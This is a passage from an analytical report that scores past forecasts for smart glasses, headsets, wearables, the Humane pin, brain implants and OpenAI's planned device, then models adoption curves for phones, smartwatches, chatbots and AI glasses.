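Dislike of being recorded cannot explain much of Humane's failure, because its pin did not record continuously or even listen for a wake word. It matters more for Friend, Bee and Limitless, whose products were useful only if they listened to people who had not bought them. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) quotes Elena Wagenmans, who runs a company that makes an AI necklace without an always-on mode, as saying that people find it "really uncomfortable" to have to ask whether a device is recording them. She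 has a commercial interest in saying so, but the subway posters suggest that she is right about at least some people.

Better models may make this problem worse, because the more an assistant can do with a day's worth of conversation, the more its maker gains from recording everything. Models small enough to run on the device would help with part of the problem, since the audio would not have to leave it. That might reassure the owner, but the microphone would still pick up what colleagues and guests say.

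Of the three causes, competition from the phone seems the most important. The R1 was cheap and did not record all the time, but owners still had little reason to carry it as well as the phone they already had. AI glasses sell in the millions despite having a camera and an unfinished assistant, and they do several things that a phone in a pocket can't.

### OpenAI's device

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was paying $6.5 billion for io Products, a hardware start-up founded by Jony Ive, the designer of the iPhone. Sam Altman already knew the difficulties because he had led an early round of investment in Humane. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Quartz, he and Ive planned a "family of devices" and wanted to ship the first by the end of 2026. Cult of Mac quotes Altman's promise to ship 100 million "faster than any company has ever shipped 100 million of something new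 before".

The launch date has slipped since then. By February 2026 The Information had reported a launch in early 2027, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). In August Bloomberg reported a launch sometime in 2027, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). The reported price also rose over the summer. In July the Chinese technology site 极客公园 gave a price of $200 to $300 in its round-up *OpenAI 硬件路线图曝光*, and in August Bloomberg reported $300 to $400.

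| Reported | Forecast | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI ships its first device with Ive | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| May 2025 | 100 million shipped, in record time | No date | Open |
| February 2026 | Smart speaker with a camera goes on sale | Early 2027 | Open |
| July 2026 | OpenAI phone enters mass production | First half of 2027 | Open |
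| August 2026 | Speaker goes on sale at $300 to $400 | 2027 | Open |

In 2026, OpenAI released a $230 keypad for controlling its coding agent. It is not the device that Altman and Ive were describing, so it is at best weak support for the original forecast.

OpenAI, the company that has spent the most on new AI hardware, apparently no longer plans to start with a wearable, if it ever did. Quartz reported in 2025 that Ive was sceptical of wearables. Reports in January 2026 described earbuds, but OpenAI's court filings later ruled out anything wearable or in-ear as the first product. Bloomberg now describes a doughnut-shaped metal speaker the size of a hockey puck, with cameras, lights and parts that move when it responds. It runs on a battery so that people can move it around the home. Forlini and Herrera mention rumours of an AI pin and glasses later.

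The speaker also raises the recording problem. The Chinese round-up argues that earlier smart speakers mostly ended up being used for alarms and weather reports because they could only hear and had to wait for someone to speak. A camera would let the assistant offer help without being asked, but only in homes where people agree to let it watch them.

A lawsuit by Apple may delay it further. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, accusing it of using former Apple employees to obtain trade secrets, and then asked for an order to stop OpenAI using the information, according to Reuters' *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). At a hearing on 14 October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant the order. OpenAI offered not to use the disputed information while the case continues, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets*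 (2026). It also agreed to have the devices of 14 employees copied for examination, as Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reported.

Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told Forlini and Herrera that Apple's case was more likely to slow and reshape the project than to stop it, for example by forcing OpenAI to redo engineering work or replace a supplier. Such changes could be costly because OpenAI had already settled the design by July. Apple also alleges that OpenAI tricked one of Apple's manufacturing partners into using a secret metal-finishing technique, and the speaker is reportedly made of metal. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. As of late November, OpenAI still had no device on sale.

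Altman's prediction of 100 million devices can only be scored against an earlier record for speed. Apple's iPad took about two and a half years to reach that number. If the speaker went on sale in spring 2027, OpenAI would have to ship the 100 millionth by autumn 2029 to match the iPad, or about 40 million a year. That is more than five times the number of AI glasses EssilorLuxottica sold in 2025, its best year so far. OpenAI has an advantage over Humane because a very large number of people already use ChatGPT. Counting its phone towards the total would also make the target easier to reach, but Altman told staff in 2025 that the device would not be a phone, and a phone is not "something new".

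## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists the main forecasts from the preceding sections that gave a number or a date and have come due. If a forecaster predicted several years, the row uses the latest year with a count. If there were several scenarios, it uses the one the forecaster preferred, and if the figure later changed, it uses the first version. A plain number in the last column is a forecast ratio.

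| Device | Forecaster and date | Prediction | Outcome | Ratio or lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display glasses | IHS, 2013 | 6.6 million in 2016 | 0.1–0.2 million | 33–66 |
| Display glasses | BI Intelligence, 2013 | 21 million Glass in 2018 | Under 0.62 million | At least 34 |
| Display glasses | Juniper, 2013 | 10 million in 2018 | 0.62 million | 16 |
| Display glasses | ABI Research, 2014 | Over 2 million in 2014 | Probably 0.1 million or less | At least 20 |
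| Display glasses | Tractica, 2015 | 5.4 million in 2020 | 0.25 million | Up to 22 |
| Display glasses | IDC, 2016 | 18.8 million in 2020 | 0.25 million | 75 |
| Display glasses | Forrester, 2016 | $3.6 billion in the US in 2025 | Under $1.9 billion (2024) | Over 2 |
| Display glasses | ABI Research, 2018 | 32.7 million in 2022 | Under 2 million to businesses | Probably over 10 |
| Headsets | Digi-Capital, 2015 | $150 billion in 2020 | $12 billion | 12.5 |
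| Headsets | Deloitte, 2016 | 2.5 million in 2016 | 9.2 million | 0.3 |
| Headsets | Goldman Sachs, 2016 | 125 million in 2025 | 3.9 million | 32 |
| Headsets | IDC, 2016 | $162 billion in 2020 | $12 billion | 13.5 |
| Headsets | IDC, 2017 | 99.4 million in 2021 | 11.2 million | 8.9 |
| Headsets | IDC, 2018 | 68.9 million in 2022 | 8.8 million | 7.8 |
| Headsets | IDC, 2020 | $72.8 billion in 2024 | $11.5 billion | About 6 |
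| Headsets | IDC, 2023 | 10.1 million in 2023 | 6.7 million | 1.5 |
| Headsets | IDC, 2024 | 9.7 million in 2024 | 7.5 million | 1.3 |
| Headsets | Sweeney, 2016 | VR in sunglasses by 2023 | Not yet | Nearly 3 years late so far |
| Camera glasses | Kagan, 2020 | 5.2 million in 2024 | 2.0–2.7 million | 1.9–2.6 |
| Camera glasses | ABI Research, January 2025 | 1.1 million in 2025 (implied) | Over 7 million | Under 0.2 |
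| Camera glasses | Zuckerberg, early 2025 | 2–5 million by end of 2025 | Over 7 million | 0.3–0.7 at most |
| Camera glasses | Counterpoint, February 2025 | 3.2 million in 2025 | Over 7 million | Under 0.5 |
| Camera glasses and headsets | IDC, September 2025 | 14.3 million in 2025 | 14.8 million | 0.96 |
| Wearables | ABI Research, 2013 | 485 million in 2018 | 129 million | 3.7 |
| Wearables | ABI Research, 2014 | 90 million in 2014 | 20–29 million | 3.1–4.6 |
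| Wearables | IDC, 2014 | 111.9 million in 2018 | 129 million | 0.9 |
| Wearables | IDC, 2015 | 126.1 million in 2019 | 166 million | 0.8 |
| Wearables | Gartner, 2018 | 179 million in 2019 | 166 million | 1.1 |
| Smartwatches | Juniper, 2013 | 36 million in 2018 | 45–51 million | 0.7–0.8 |
| Smartwatches | BI Intelligence, 2014 | 91.6 million in 2018 | 45–51 million | 1.8–2.0 |
| Apple Watch | Stock analysts' average, 2015 | 22.5 million in 2015 | About 12 million | 1.9 |
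| Smart bands | Canalys, February 2014 | 45 million in 2017 | About 33 million | 1.4 |
| Basic bands | Canalys, September 2014 | 15 million in 2015 | Over 37 million | Under 0.4 |
| Earbuds | Trefis, 2017 | 22 million AirPods in 2017 | 14–16 million | 1.5 |
| Earbuds | Kuo, 2018 | 50–55 million AirPods in 2019 | 60 million | 0.8–0.9 |
| Earbuds | Gartner, 2018 | 46 million in 2019 | 170.5 million | 0.3 |
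| AI pin | Humane | 100,000 in the first year | About 10,000 in four months | About 10 |
| EEG and similar headsets | Facebook, 2017 | Typing by thought by 2022 | Project ended | At least 4 years late |
| Muscle wristband | Thalmic, 2013 | Myo to consumers in early 2014 | Rescheduled to September 2014 | At least 6 months late |
| Muscle wristband | Reardon, 2019 | On sale within five years | September 2025 | 10 months late |
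| Muscle wristband | Meta, internal plan | On sale in 2024 | September 2025 | About 1 year late |
| Brain implant | Cyberkinetics, 2004 | On sale in 2007 or 2008 | Never | At least 18 years late |
| Brain implant | Musk, 2017 | On sale in about 2021 | Not yet | At least 5 years late |
| Brain implant | Musk, 2019 | Trial approval by end of 2020 | May 2023 | 2.4 years late |
| Brain implant | Musk, February 2021 | First patient by end of 2021 | January 2024 | 2.1 years late |
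| Brain implant | Neuralink plan, 2023 | 38 surgeries by end of 2025 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Brain implant | Musk, 2024 | "High single digits" in 2024 | 3 | 2.3–3 |
| Brain implant | Musk, 2024 | Over 1,000 people by 2026 | More than 30 | Up to 33 |
| Brain implant | Musk, January 2025 | 20–30 more in 2025 | 16 | 1.3–1.9 |
| Brain implant | Musk, April 2025 | Vision implant in 2025 | Not by May 2026 | At least 4 months late |
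| Worn computers | Kurzweil, 1999 | Common in clothing and jewellery by 2009 | About 2019 | About 10 years late |
| Display glasses | Kurzweil, 1999 | Main interface by 2019 | Not yet | At least 6 years late |

### How often forecasters missed, and which way

Forty of these forecasts predicted a quantity. If we generously count a forecast as roughly right when it was between half and twice the outcome, using the midpoint of any range, 20 were too high, 14 were roughly right and 6 were too low. The median forecast was about twice the outcome, but the ratio varied greatly by device.

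| Device | Forecasts | Too high | Roughly right | Too low | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display glasses | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | About 20 |
| AI pin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | About 10 |
| Headsets | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | About 8 |
| Brain implants | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Watches, bands and wearables in general | 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Earbuds | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Camera glasses | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | About 0.5 |

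The other 12 forecasts gave a date for an event, and every date was too early, by a median of about two and a half years. The median will grow because six of the events have still not happened.

### Testing the explanations

Forecasters may underestimate how much people mind wearing something conspicuous or having surgery. Fifteen of the 22 forecasts for devices worn on the face were too high, compared with 3 of the 14 for devices worn on the wrist, in the ear or on clothing. But most analysts' forecasts for camera glasses were too low, even though the glasses sit on the face and film strangers. Implants are the most invasive of the devices, yet Neuralink's plan was too high by only a factor of two. Neuralink was counting the operations it intended to do, so it did not have to estimate how many people would want one. An unwelcome feature also causes a forecasting error only if the forecaster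 allows too little for it. The analysts of 2013 listed looks and privacy among the obstacles to smart glasses and still predicted millions.

The forecast errors in the table line up much better with whether the device did a job from the first day. Bands counted steps, earbuds played music, and camera glasses were also sunglasses and headphones. Of the 18 forecasts for devices like these, 3 were too high, 10 were roughly right and 5 were too low. Display glasses, headsets and the AI pin depended on uses that nobody had yet made work. Headsets could already play games, but Goldman Sachs and IDC expected people to use them for much more. Of the 18 forecasts for this second group, 15 were too high.

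This judgement may be hindsight, since it is easy to call a product useful once it has sold. But two analysts made such judgements beforehand. IHS's Ahadome questioned the usefulness of Glass, and IDC's Llamas called fitness trackers easy to understand.

Who made a forecast explains less about its accuracy than one might expect. Juniper and BI Intelligence were each more than ten times further off on glasses than on watches. Founders have an incentive to promise too much, and Musk, Humane, Facebook and Cyberkinetics all did, but Zuckerberg promised too little. Expertise helps in some cases. Luu found that the relatively accurate futurists had deep knowledge of the field they were predicting, and the Meta staff who scheduled the wristband may have had it too. Musk also had deep knowledge of his field, but his dates were still inaccurate.

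Whether the product was already on sale also mattered, but mainly for forecasts of the next year or so. Twelve forecasts were for a product already on sale and came due by the end of the following calendar year. Six were roughly right, five were too low, and one, ABI's 90 million wearables, was more than twice the outcome. For products not yet launched, forecasts over the same period ranged from 0.3 times the outcome (Deloitte) to at least 20 times (ABI's smart glasses).

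Sales history did not help much with longer forecasts. Of the 18 forecasts that looked four or more years ahead, 14 were too high, including IDC's headset forecasts from 2017 onwards, when it already had sales counts. The four that were roughly right were all for smartwatches or wearables in general. Forecasters can take the starting point from past sales, but a five-year forecast depends almost entirely on the growth rate. Analysts assumed that display glasses and headsets would grow like a product people had already decided they wanted.

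### Private plans and low scenarios

Internal plans were more accurate than public statements in two cases. Neuralink's 2023 investor plan now looks about four times too high for the end of 2026, while Musk's public figure of 1,000 looks up to 33 times too high. Meta's internal schedule from February 2023 had the correct year for its wristband, while Reardon's public date was at least ten months too early.

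Meta had an advantage partly because it made its plan more than three years after Reardon's remark. Private plans were not always better than public predictions, since Musk's public number for 2024 was closer to the actual figure than the investor plan's.

When analysts published several scenarios for display glasses and headsets, the lowest was the most accurate. IHS's pessimistic case and Goldman Sachs's slow case for revenue were both about twice the actual figure. IHS's preferred case was at least 33 times too high, and Goldman Sachs's was about seven times too high.

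The lowest scenario is therefore a sensible forecast for a device that still lacks an everyday use, but it would have been a poor one for camera glasses in 2025, when even Zuckerberg's higher figure was too low.

### What broader studies of forecasts found

Researchers have scored technology forecasts since at least the 1970s. The share they found to be correct ranges from 14% to 80%, mostly because they asked different questions.

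Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, reviewed dozens of published forecasts from the 1960s onwards in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* (1989) reports that he found only about 20% of them accurate. His sources included corporate studies and business magazines, so his sample is the closest to the market forecasts for worn devices. He advised forecasters to ask who the customers are and whether a product offers them a real benefit over what they already have.

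One of his cases closely resembles the AI pin. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of extracts from the book, describes a 1969 study for AT&T that forecast 3 million picture telephones in use in the United States by 1985, bringing in $5 billion. The phones were expensive, but Schnaars thought the main problem was that callers had little need to see each other and the ordinary telephone was good enough. Humane's pin similarly had to compete with the smartphone.

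Fax machines, by contrast, did catch on, but later than predicted. In 1968 an executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years, but sales took until 1987 to reach nearly 300,000. *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, a later commentary, points out that many of the failures described in the book, including picture phones, eventually arrived in another form. It argues that an error of 20 years hardly matters to someone imagining the distant future but is ruinous for a company deciding what to build.

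In a 1967 book, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45% had an average rating of "good" or better, which Albright counted as accurate. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best predictions, and human hibernation was among the worst.

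Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their list of 100 innovations. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds that correspond to chances of up to 83%, so they must have thought each of the 100 more likely than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their average Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, and lower scores are better.

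Muehlhauser cautions that without a comparison, such as a poll of experts from 1967, nobody can tell how hard the predictions were. *The track record of futurists seems fine* has the same problem. It scores about half of Isaac Asimov's predictions and about 35% of Robert Heinlein's as correct, but notes that there is no clear benchmark for a good score.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly mattered. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success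 rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

This test is strict but not unreasonable when applied to the 12 late events in the combined table. In 2019, Musk allowed about 17 months for trial approval, which gave him a margin of five months, but the approval came 29 months late. Reardon would pass if his date was five years away when he gave it, because his margin would be 18 months and the band was 10 months late.

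Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, used the same test in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) on 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Forecasts about technology succeeded 37% of the time, and forecasts about the economy only 18%. A sales forecast is partly a forecast about the economy, which may be one reason market forecasts do so badly. Success rates were similar for forecasts ten years ahead (34%) and more than twenty years ahead (36%), but the test allows a wider margin of error for longer forecasts.

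Mullins found that forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study, which makes the gap less convincing. Extending trends also worked badly for headsets, where IDC projected growth from a year when cheap phone holders inflated the total. Trends predict well when they are long and steady, like the city populations in one of the United Nations documents Mullins used.

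Kott and Perconti reached the most favourable result. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76. The scientists judged whether the technology existed in any technologically developed country, as a proven prototype, a product on sale or a system in at least experimental use. The test deliberately ignored how widely the technology had been adopted. Smart glasses with displays, headsets and muscle-reading wristbands would all have passed it years ago. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a 2025 summary for NATO, Kott and Perconti recommended such forecasts for planning research. Existence is a reasonable test for that purpose, but it is the wrong test for a company deciding how many glasses to make.

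| Study | What it scored | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnaars, *Megamistakes* | Business and technology forecasts | Accurate or not | About 20% |
| Albright | 100 innovations due by 2000 | Average rating by eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Date within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, more than 10 years ahead | Date within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
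| Mullins | Technology, at least 10 years ahead | Date within 30% of the forecast period | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | The technology exists | 76% |

Forecasts for the coming year are also more accurate here. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80% of the magazine's yearly outlooks correctly predicted an industry's direction.

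Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that predicted events came early as often as late, but all 12 events with predicted dates in the combined worn-device table came late or never happened. Part of the difference may be that many of Mullins's documents came from governments and the United Nations, which had no product to sell. An average of early and late arrivals also has to leave out events that never happened, which would remove six of the 12 here.

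### Whether computing is easier to predict

The studies largely agree that forecasts about computing and information technology have been more accurate than forecasts in other fields. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, and no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti's experts scored forecasts about gathering and processing information at 0.87 and those about weapons, vehicles and protection at 0.65. Fye and colleagues found computing and robotics forecasts more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Schnaars called most forecasts of growth markets "grossly optimistic" and named computers as the only industry where such predictions had consistently come true.

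Smart glasses and headsets are computers, yet forecasts for them were among the worst in the table. This is probably because the successful computing forecasts relied on the steady fall in the cost of calculation, a trend that Albright suggested was already visible in 1967. Cheaper chips do little about battery weight, heat next to the face or the thickness of the skull. Kurzweil was likewise roughly right about computing power but wrong about what people would wear.

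*How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes* adds an economic reason. Many industries gain from better chips, so they share the cost of improving them whether or not any one product succeeds. AT&T's picture phone, by contrast, depended on what AT&T's own customers wanted. On this view, a wearable is more like the picture phone than the chip. That fits the table well, although customers have wanted some wearables, such as watches and earbuds.

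### A sample of famous failures

The table over-represents famous flops and bold numbers. Even if forecasters were unbiased, their forecasts would tend to look low for a device chosen because it later sold well and high for one chosen because it failed. This could explain part of the gap between earbuds and display glasses. IDC also made 10 of the 40 numerical forecasts, so its forecasting habits strongly affect the overall results.

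To get a fair sample, researchers would start with forecasts rather than devices, collecting everything a set of firms published in a given year about every new product, including paid reports that no newspaper covered. They would settle the definitions before looking up any outcomes, and compare each forecast with a simple one, such as "next year's sales will equal this year's". Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, describes an even better design, in which researchers run new forecasting experiments and wait at least ten years for the results. Even a careful study may be unable to verify many of its forecasts. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could verify only 435 of them.

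The fact that 20 of the 40 forecasts were too high is therefore weak evidence about forecasters as a group. Other findings are more reliable. Removing the four Glass-era forecasts for display glasses, from 2013 and 2014, lowers the overall median ratio only from about 2 to 1.9, and the four later forecasts for display glasses still have a median of about 16. Juniper made its forecasts for watches and glasses in 2013, before anyone knew which would sell, so hindsight cannot have affected either forecast.

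Longer-range forecasts also had larger errors, even when the same firm was forecasting the same product. IDC's four headset forecasts from 2016 to 2020 looked four years ahead and were 6 to 13.5 times too high, while its forecasts for 2023 and 2024 looked less than a year ahead and were at most 1.5 times too high.

The finding that every dated event came late is less certain, because the press reports missed deadlines but not products that ship on time. This bias affects the Neuralink case least, since nearly all of Musk's predicted dates for its first human trials are on record, and he missed all of them.

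## How fast interfaces spread, and what that implies for AI mediation

Surveys show roughly when a tenth and then half of Americans had each earlier device. These dates help check the growth rates that analysts guessed for worn devices. Most of the figures are American because the United States has the longest survey series.

### From one person in ten to one in two

The first American mobile network opened in Chicago in 1983. A chart in the Federal Communications Commission's *Eighth Annual CMRS Competition Report* (2003) shows 24 million subscribers in 1994 and 34 million in 1995, about 9% and 13% of the population. Mobile phones therefore took 11 to 12 years to reach one in ten Americans.

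The date when half of Americans had cell phones depends on whether the measure covers the whole population, adults or households. The FCC put subscriptions at roughly 49% of the population, including children, at the end of 2002 and about 54% a year later. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) gives 62% of adults for October 2002. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Homes With Cell Phones Nearly Double in First Half of Decade* (2009) gives 36% of households in 1998 and 71% in 2005, which puts the halfway point around 2001. Reaching half took 17 to 19 years, depending on the measure.

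It is hard to measure how fast smartphones spread because their starting date is unclear. Asymco's *When will smartphones reach saturation in the US* (2012) counts from 2004 or 2005, when BlackBerry and Treo phones became widely available, but notes that some models were in production by 2001. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of Americans aged 12 and over, puts ownership at 10% in 2009, eight years after 2001, and 53% in 2013. PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift*, which summarises an analysis by Michael DeGusta, also finds that smartphones took about eight years to reach 10%. They reached 40% two and a half years later, which PhoneArena credits to the iPhone opening the market beyond business travellers.

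Asymco also correctly predicted, in April 2012, that smartphones would reach saturation between 2017 and 2019, defining saturation as over 80% of individuals. Edison Research measured 81% in 2017, and Pew measured 81% of adults in February 2019. PhoneArena suggested that smartphones might go from 40% to 75% in two and a half years, half the time television had needed, but they took four years or a little more.

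Amazon began selling its Echo smart speaker in late 2014. Edison Research found that 7% of Americans had a smart speaker in 2017, 18% in 2018 and 33% in 2021. Ownership then stayed between 33% and 36% until 2025 and reached 39% in 2026. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that worldwide shipments will fall 6% this year, partly because voice assistants on phones and tablets compete with the speakers.

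Nearly 9% of American adults owned a smartwatch in June 2017, according to the market research firm NPD (Carufel, 2017, in *PR pulse*). NPD forecast growth of nearly 60% by the end of 2018, which would have brought ownership to about 14%. That was slightly low, because later NPD data reported by 9to5Mac put ownership at 12% in December 2017 and 16% a year later. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), put it at 37% in February 2026.

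Headsets have spread least. Parks Associates' *How Many Consumers Actually Have VR Headsets?* (2016) found that 2% of American households with broadband owned one, and the firm later reported 8% in *Virtual reality headsets only owned by 8% of U.S. broadband users*. Many more people have tried a headset than own one. AR Insider's *New Study Reveals 33 Percent of U.S. Adults Have Tried VR* (2026) attributes the past year's growth in use to arcades and similar venues. Ownership may be higher among teenagers. XR Association's *One in Five Teens Own a Virtual Reality Headset* (2025), a trade body's survey of 600 teenagers, found that 20% owned one.

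| Device | First sold in the US | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Latest share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 11–12 | 17–19 | 98% of adults | FCC, Census Bureau, Pew |
| Smartphone | 2001–2005 | 4–8 | 8–12 | 91% of adults | Edison Research, Pew |
| Smart speaker | 2014 | 2–3 | Not reached after 11 | 35–39% | Edison Research, Pew |
| Smartwatch | 2013 | 4–5 | Not reached after 13 | 37% of adults | NPD, Pew |
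| VR headset | 2016 | Unclear after 10 | Not reached after 10 | 8% of broadband households (undated) | Parks Associates |

### The logistic curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as the remaining people become harder to persuade. The logistic curve describes this shape:

share = *K* ÷ (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate, and *t*₀ is the date when the share reaches half of the ceiling. Rearranging gives ln(share ÷ (*K* − share)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀). If the ceiling is 100%, the left side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, when the share is 10%, and zero when it is 50%. Going from 10% to 50% therefore takes about 2.2 ÷ *r* years.

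Edison Research's smartphone figures for 2009 and 2013 give *r* = 0.58, so smartphones took 3.8 years to go from 10% to 50%. Mobile phones took about eight years, which gives *r* = 0.27. Smartwatches went from 10% in the second half of 2017 to 37% in early 2026, which gives an *r* of about 0.2. At that rate, they would take 11 years to go from 10% to 50%, reaching 50% around 2028 or 2029.

To apply these rates to AI glasses, we need a starting share. Companies had sold about 12 million pairs worldwide by mid-2026. If half went to Americans who still wear them, about 2% of the country's 270 million adults have a pair. Forrester's *Meta Connect 2025* (2025) reports that 17% of online adults said they had used smart glasses in 2025, up from 4% a year earlier. But 17% would be over 40 million people, several times the number of AI glasses sold worldwide by then, so most of them must have tried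 somebody else's pair or had another product in mind.

| AI glasses spread like | Ceiling | *r* | 10% of US adults | 50% of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 100% | 0.58 | 2029 | 2033 |
| Mobile phones | 100% | 0.27 | 2032 | About 2041 |
| Smartwatches | 100% | 0.20 | 2035 | About 2046 |
| Smartwatches | 40% | 0.41 | Early 2031 | Never |

The last row matters most. If *K* is 40%, the share of adults who own the device approaches but never passes 40%, so it never reaches half, however fast the device spreads at first. Glasses on this path would reach 10% four years earlier than glasses on the slower smartwatch path, but the slower path would eventually overtake them.

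A 40% ceiling also fits the smartwatch data better. The formula assumes a constant growth rate. With a ceiling of 100%, the rate fell from 0.33 during 2018 to an average of 0.16 from then until 2026. With a ceiling of 40%, it stayed close to constant, going from 0.44 to 0.41. This is suggestive at best, because it rests on three data points from two surveys.

The early part of an adoption curve is a poor guide to the rest. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, fitted to the 7% and 18% for smart speakers, would have predicted that half of Americans would own one by mid-2019. The actual share that year was 23%. The same method, applied to smartphone ownership of 10% in 2009 and 14% in 2010, would have put the halfway point in late 2014, about two years too late. Asymco's *When will the European Union Five reach smartphone saturation?* (2013) applied a logistic curve only once more than half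 of phone users had a smartphone, which is much safer.

IDC forecasts that 27.3 million pairs of display-less glasses will ship in 2030, which gives a rough check on the table. If shipments grow steadily until then, half go to the United States and each pair lasts three years, about 13% of American adults will have a pair at the end of 2030. The share would be 22% if the glasses spread as fast as smartphones did, and 5% if they spread at the slower rate of smartwatches.

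### Hearing aids and cochlear implants

Hearing aids and cochlear implants are closer precedents than phones and speakers for devices that people wear for long periods or have surgically implanted. Hearing aids and cochlear implants have both had decades to spread.

The US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders reports that fewer than one in three Americans aged 70 or over who could benefit from a hearing aid have ever used one. Among those aged 20 to 69, about one in six have. The World Health Organization's *World Report on Hearing* (2021) estimated that 17% of people worldwide who could benefit from a hearing aid use one. Cost and stigma explain much of this, as does the gradual onset of hearing loss, which leads people to put off doing anything about it.

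The US regulator approved the first cochlear implant for adults in 1984. Four decades later, by common estimates, only 5% to 10% of eligible American adults have one. Uptake is far higher among eligible children, at about half in the United States and around 90% in some countries that screen newborns and pay for the operation. Reluctance to have surgery therefore depends on circumstances, and most families accept it when doctors find patients early, the benefit is large and someone else pays.

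Few people would get brain implants if uptake matched that of cochlear implants among adults. Even if all of the roughly 302,000 Americans with a spinal cord injury were eligible, 5% to 10% would be 15,000 to 30,000 people, or about one year of surgeries at Neuralink's target for 2031. Uptake among paralysed patients could be much higher, because paralysis is more disabling than hearing loss and some people who could have a cochlear implant can use hearing aids instead. Neuralink's long waiting list also suggests that uptake might be higher.

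Hearing aids are also becoming available as software. In 2024 the US regulator authorised Apple to offer a hearing-aid function on its AirPods Pro earbuds. People who already own the earbuds avoid most of the cost of a hearing aid and some of the stigma.

### Chatbots needed no new device

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 18% of American adults used it in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Chatbots therefore passed 10% in under eight months. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% used any chatbot in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. Chatbots took about three years to reach half of adults, compared with 8 to 12 years for the smartphone.

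Pew's figures may slightly understate the rise. Until 2025 Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use it, so someone who tried it once and gave up would now answer no.

Adoption has also been fast in other countries. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which surveyed Korean workers, finds that adoption there is roughly twice the American rate and that AI spread much faster than the early internet. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) cites 2025 adoption rates in the European Union of 49.0% among people with high education, 25.7% among those with medium education and 22.3% among those with low education.

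Anthropic (2025), which sells a chatbot, attributes AI's fast adoption to its usefulness, its use of existing digital infrastructure, and an interface that only requires users to type or speak. The existing infrastructure probably explains most of the speed. When ChatGPT came out, close to nine in ten American adults already had a smartphone, a level that had taken about two decades to reach.

After that head start, chatbots spread no faster than smartphones had. ChatGPT's growth from 18% to 44% gives an *r* of about 0.49, a little below the smartphone's 0.58. Use among the youngest adults has nearly stopped growing, going from 58% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, while use among people aged 65 and over almost doubled, from 10% to 19%.

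Many adults who don't use chatbots do not intend to start. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, 54% cited concern about their personal information and 45% cited distrust of the answers. Only 29% cited not knowing how to use a chatbot. About a fifth of non-users said they were at least somewhat likely to use one within a year. If all of them did, the share of adults using chatbots would rise to about 60%. Two fifths of non-users, a fifth of all adults, said they were not at all likely to.

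### Which history applies to which route

AI can mediate between a person and the world through software on phones and computers, new wearable devices, or implants. People often use the history of hardware to predict how all three will spread, but that history fits some better than others.

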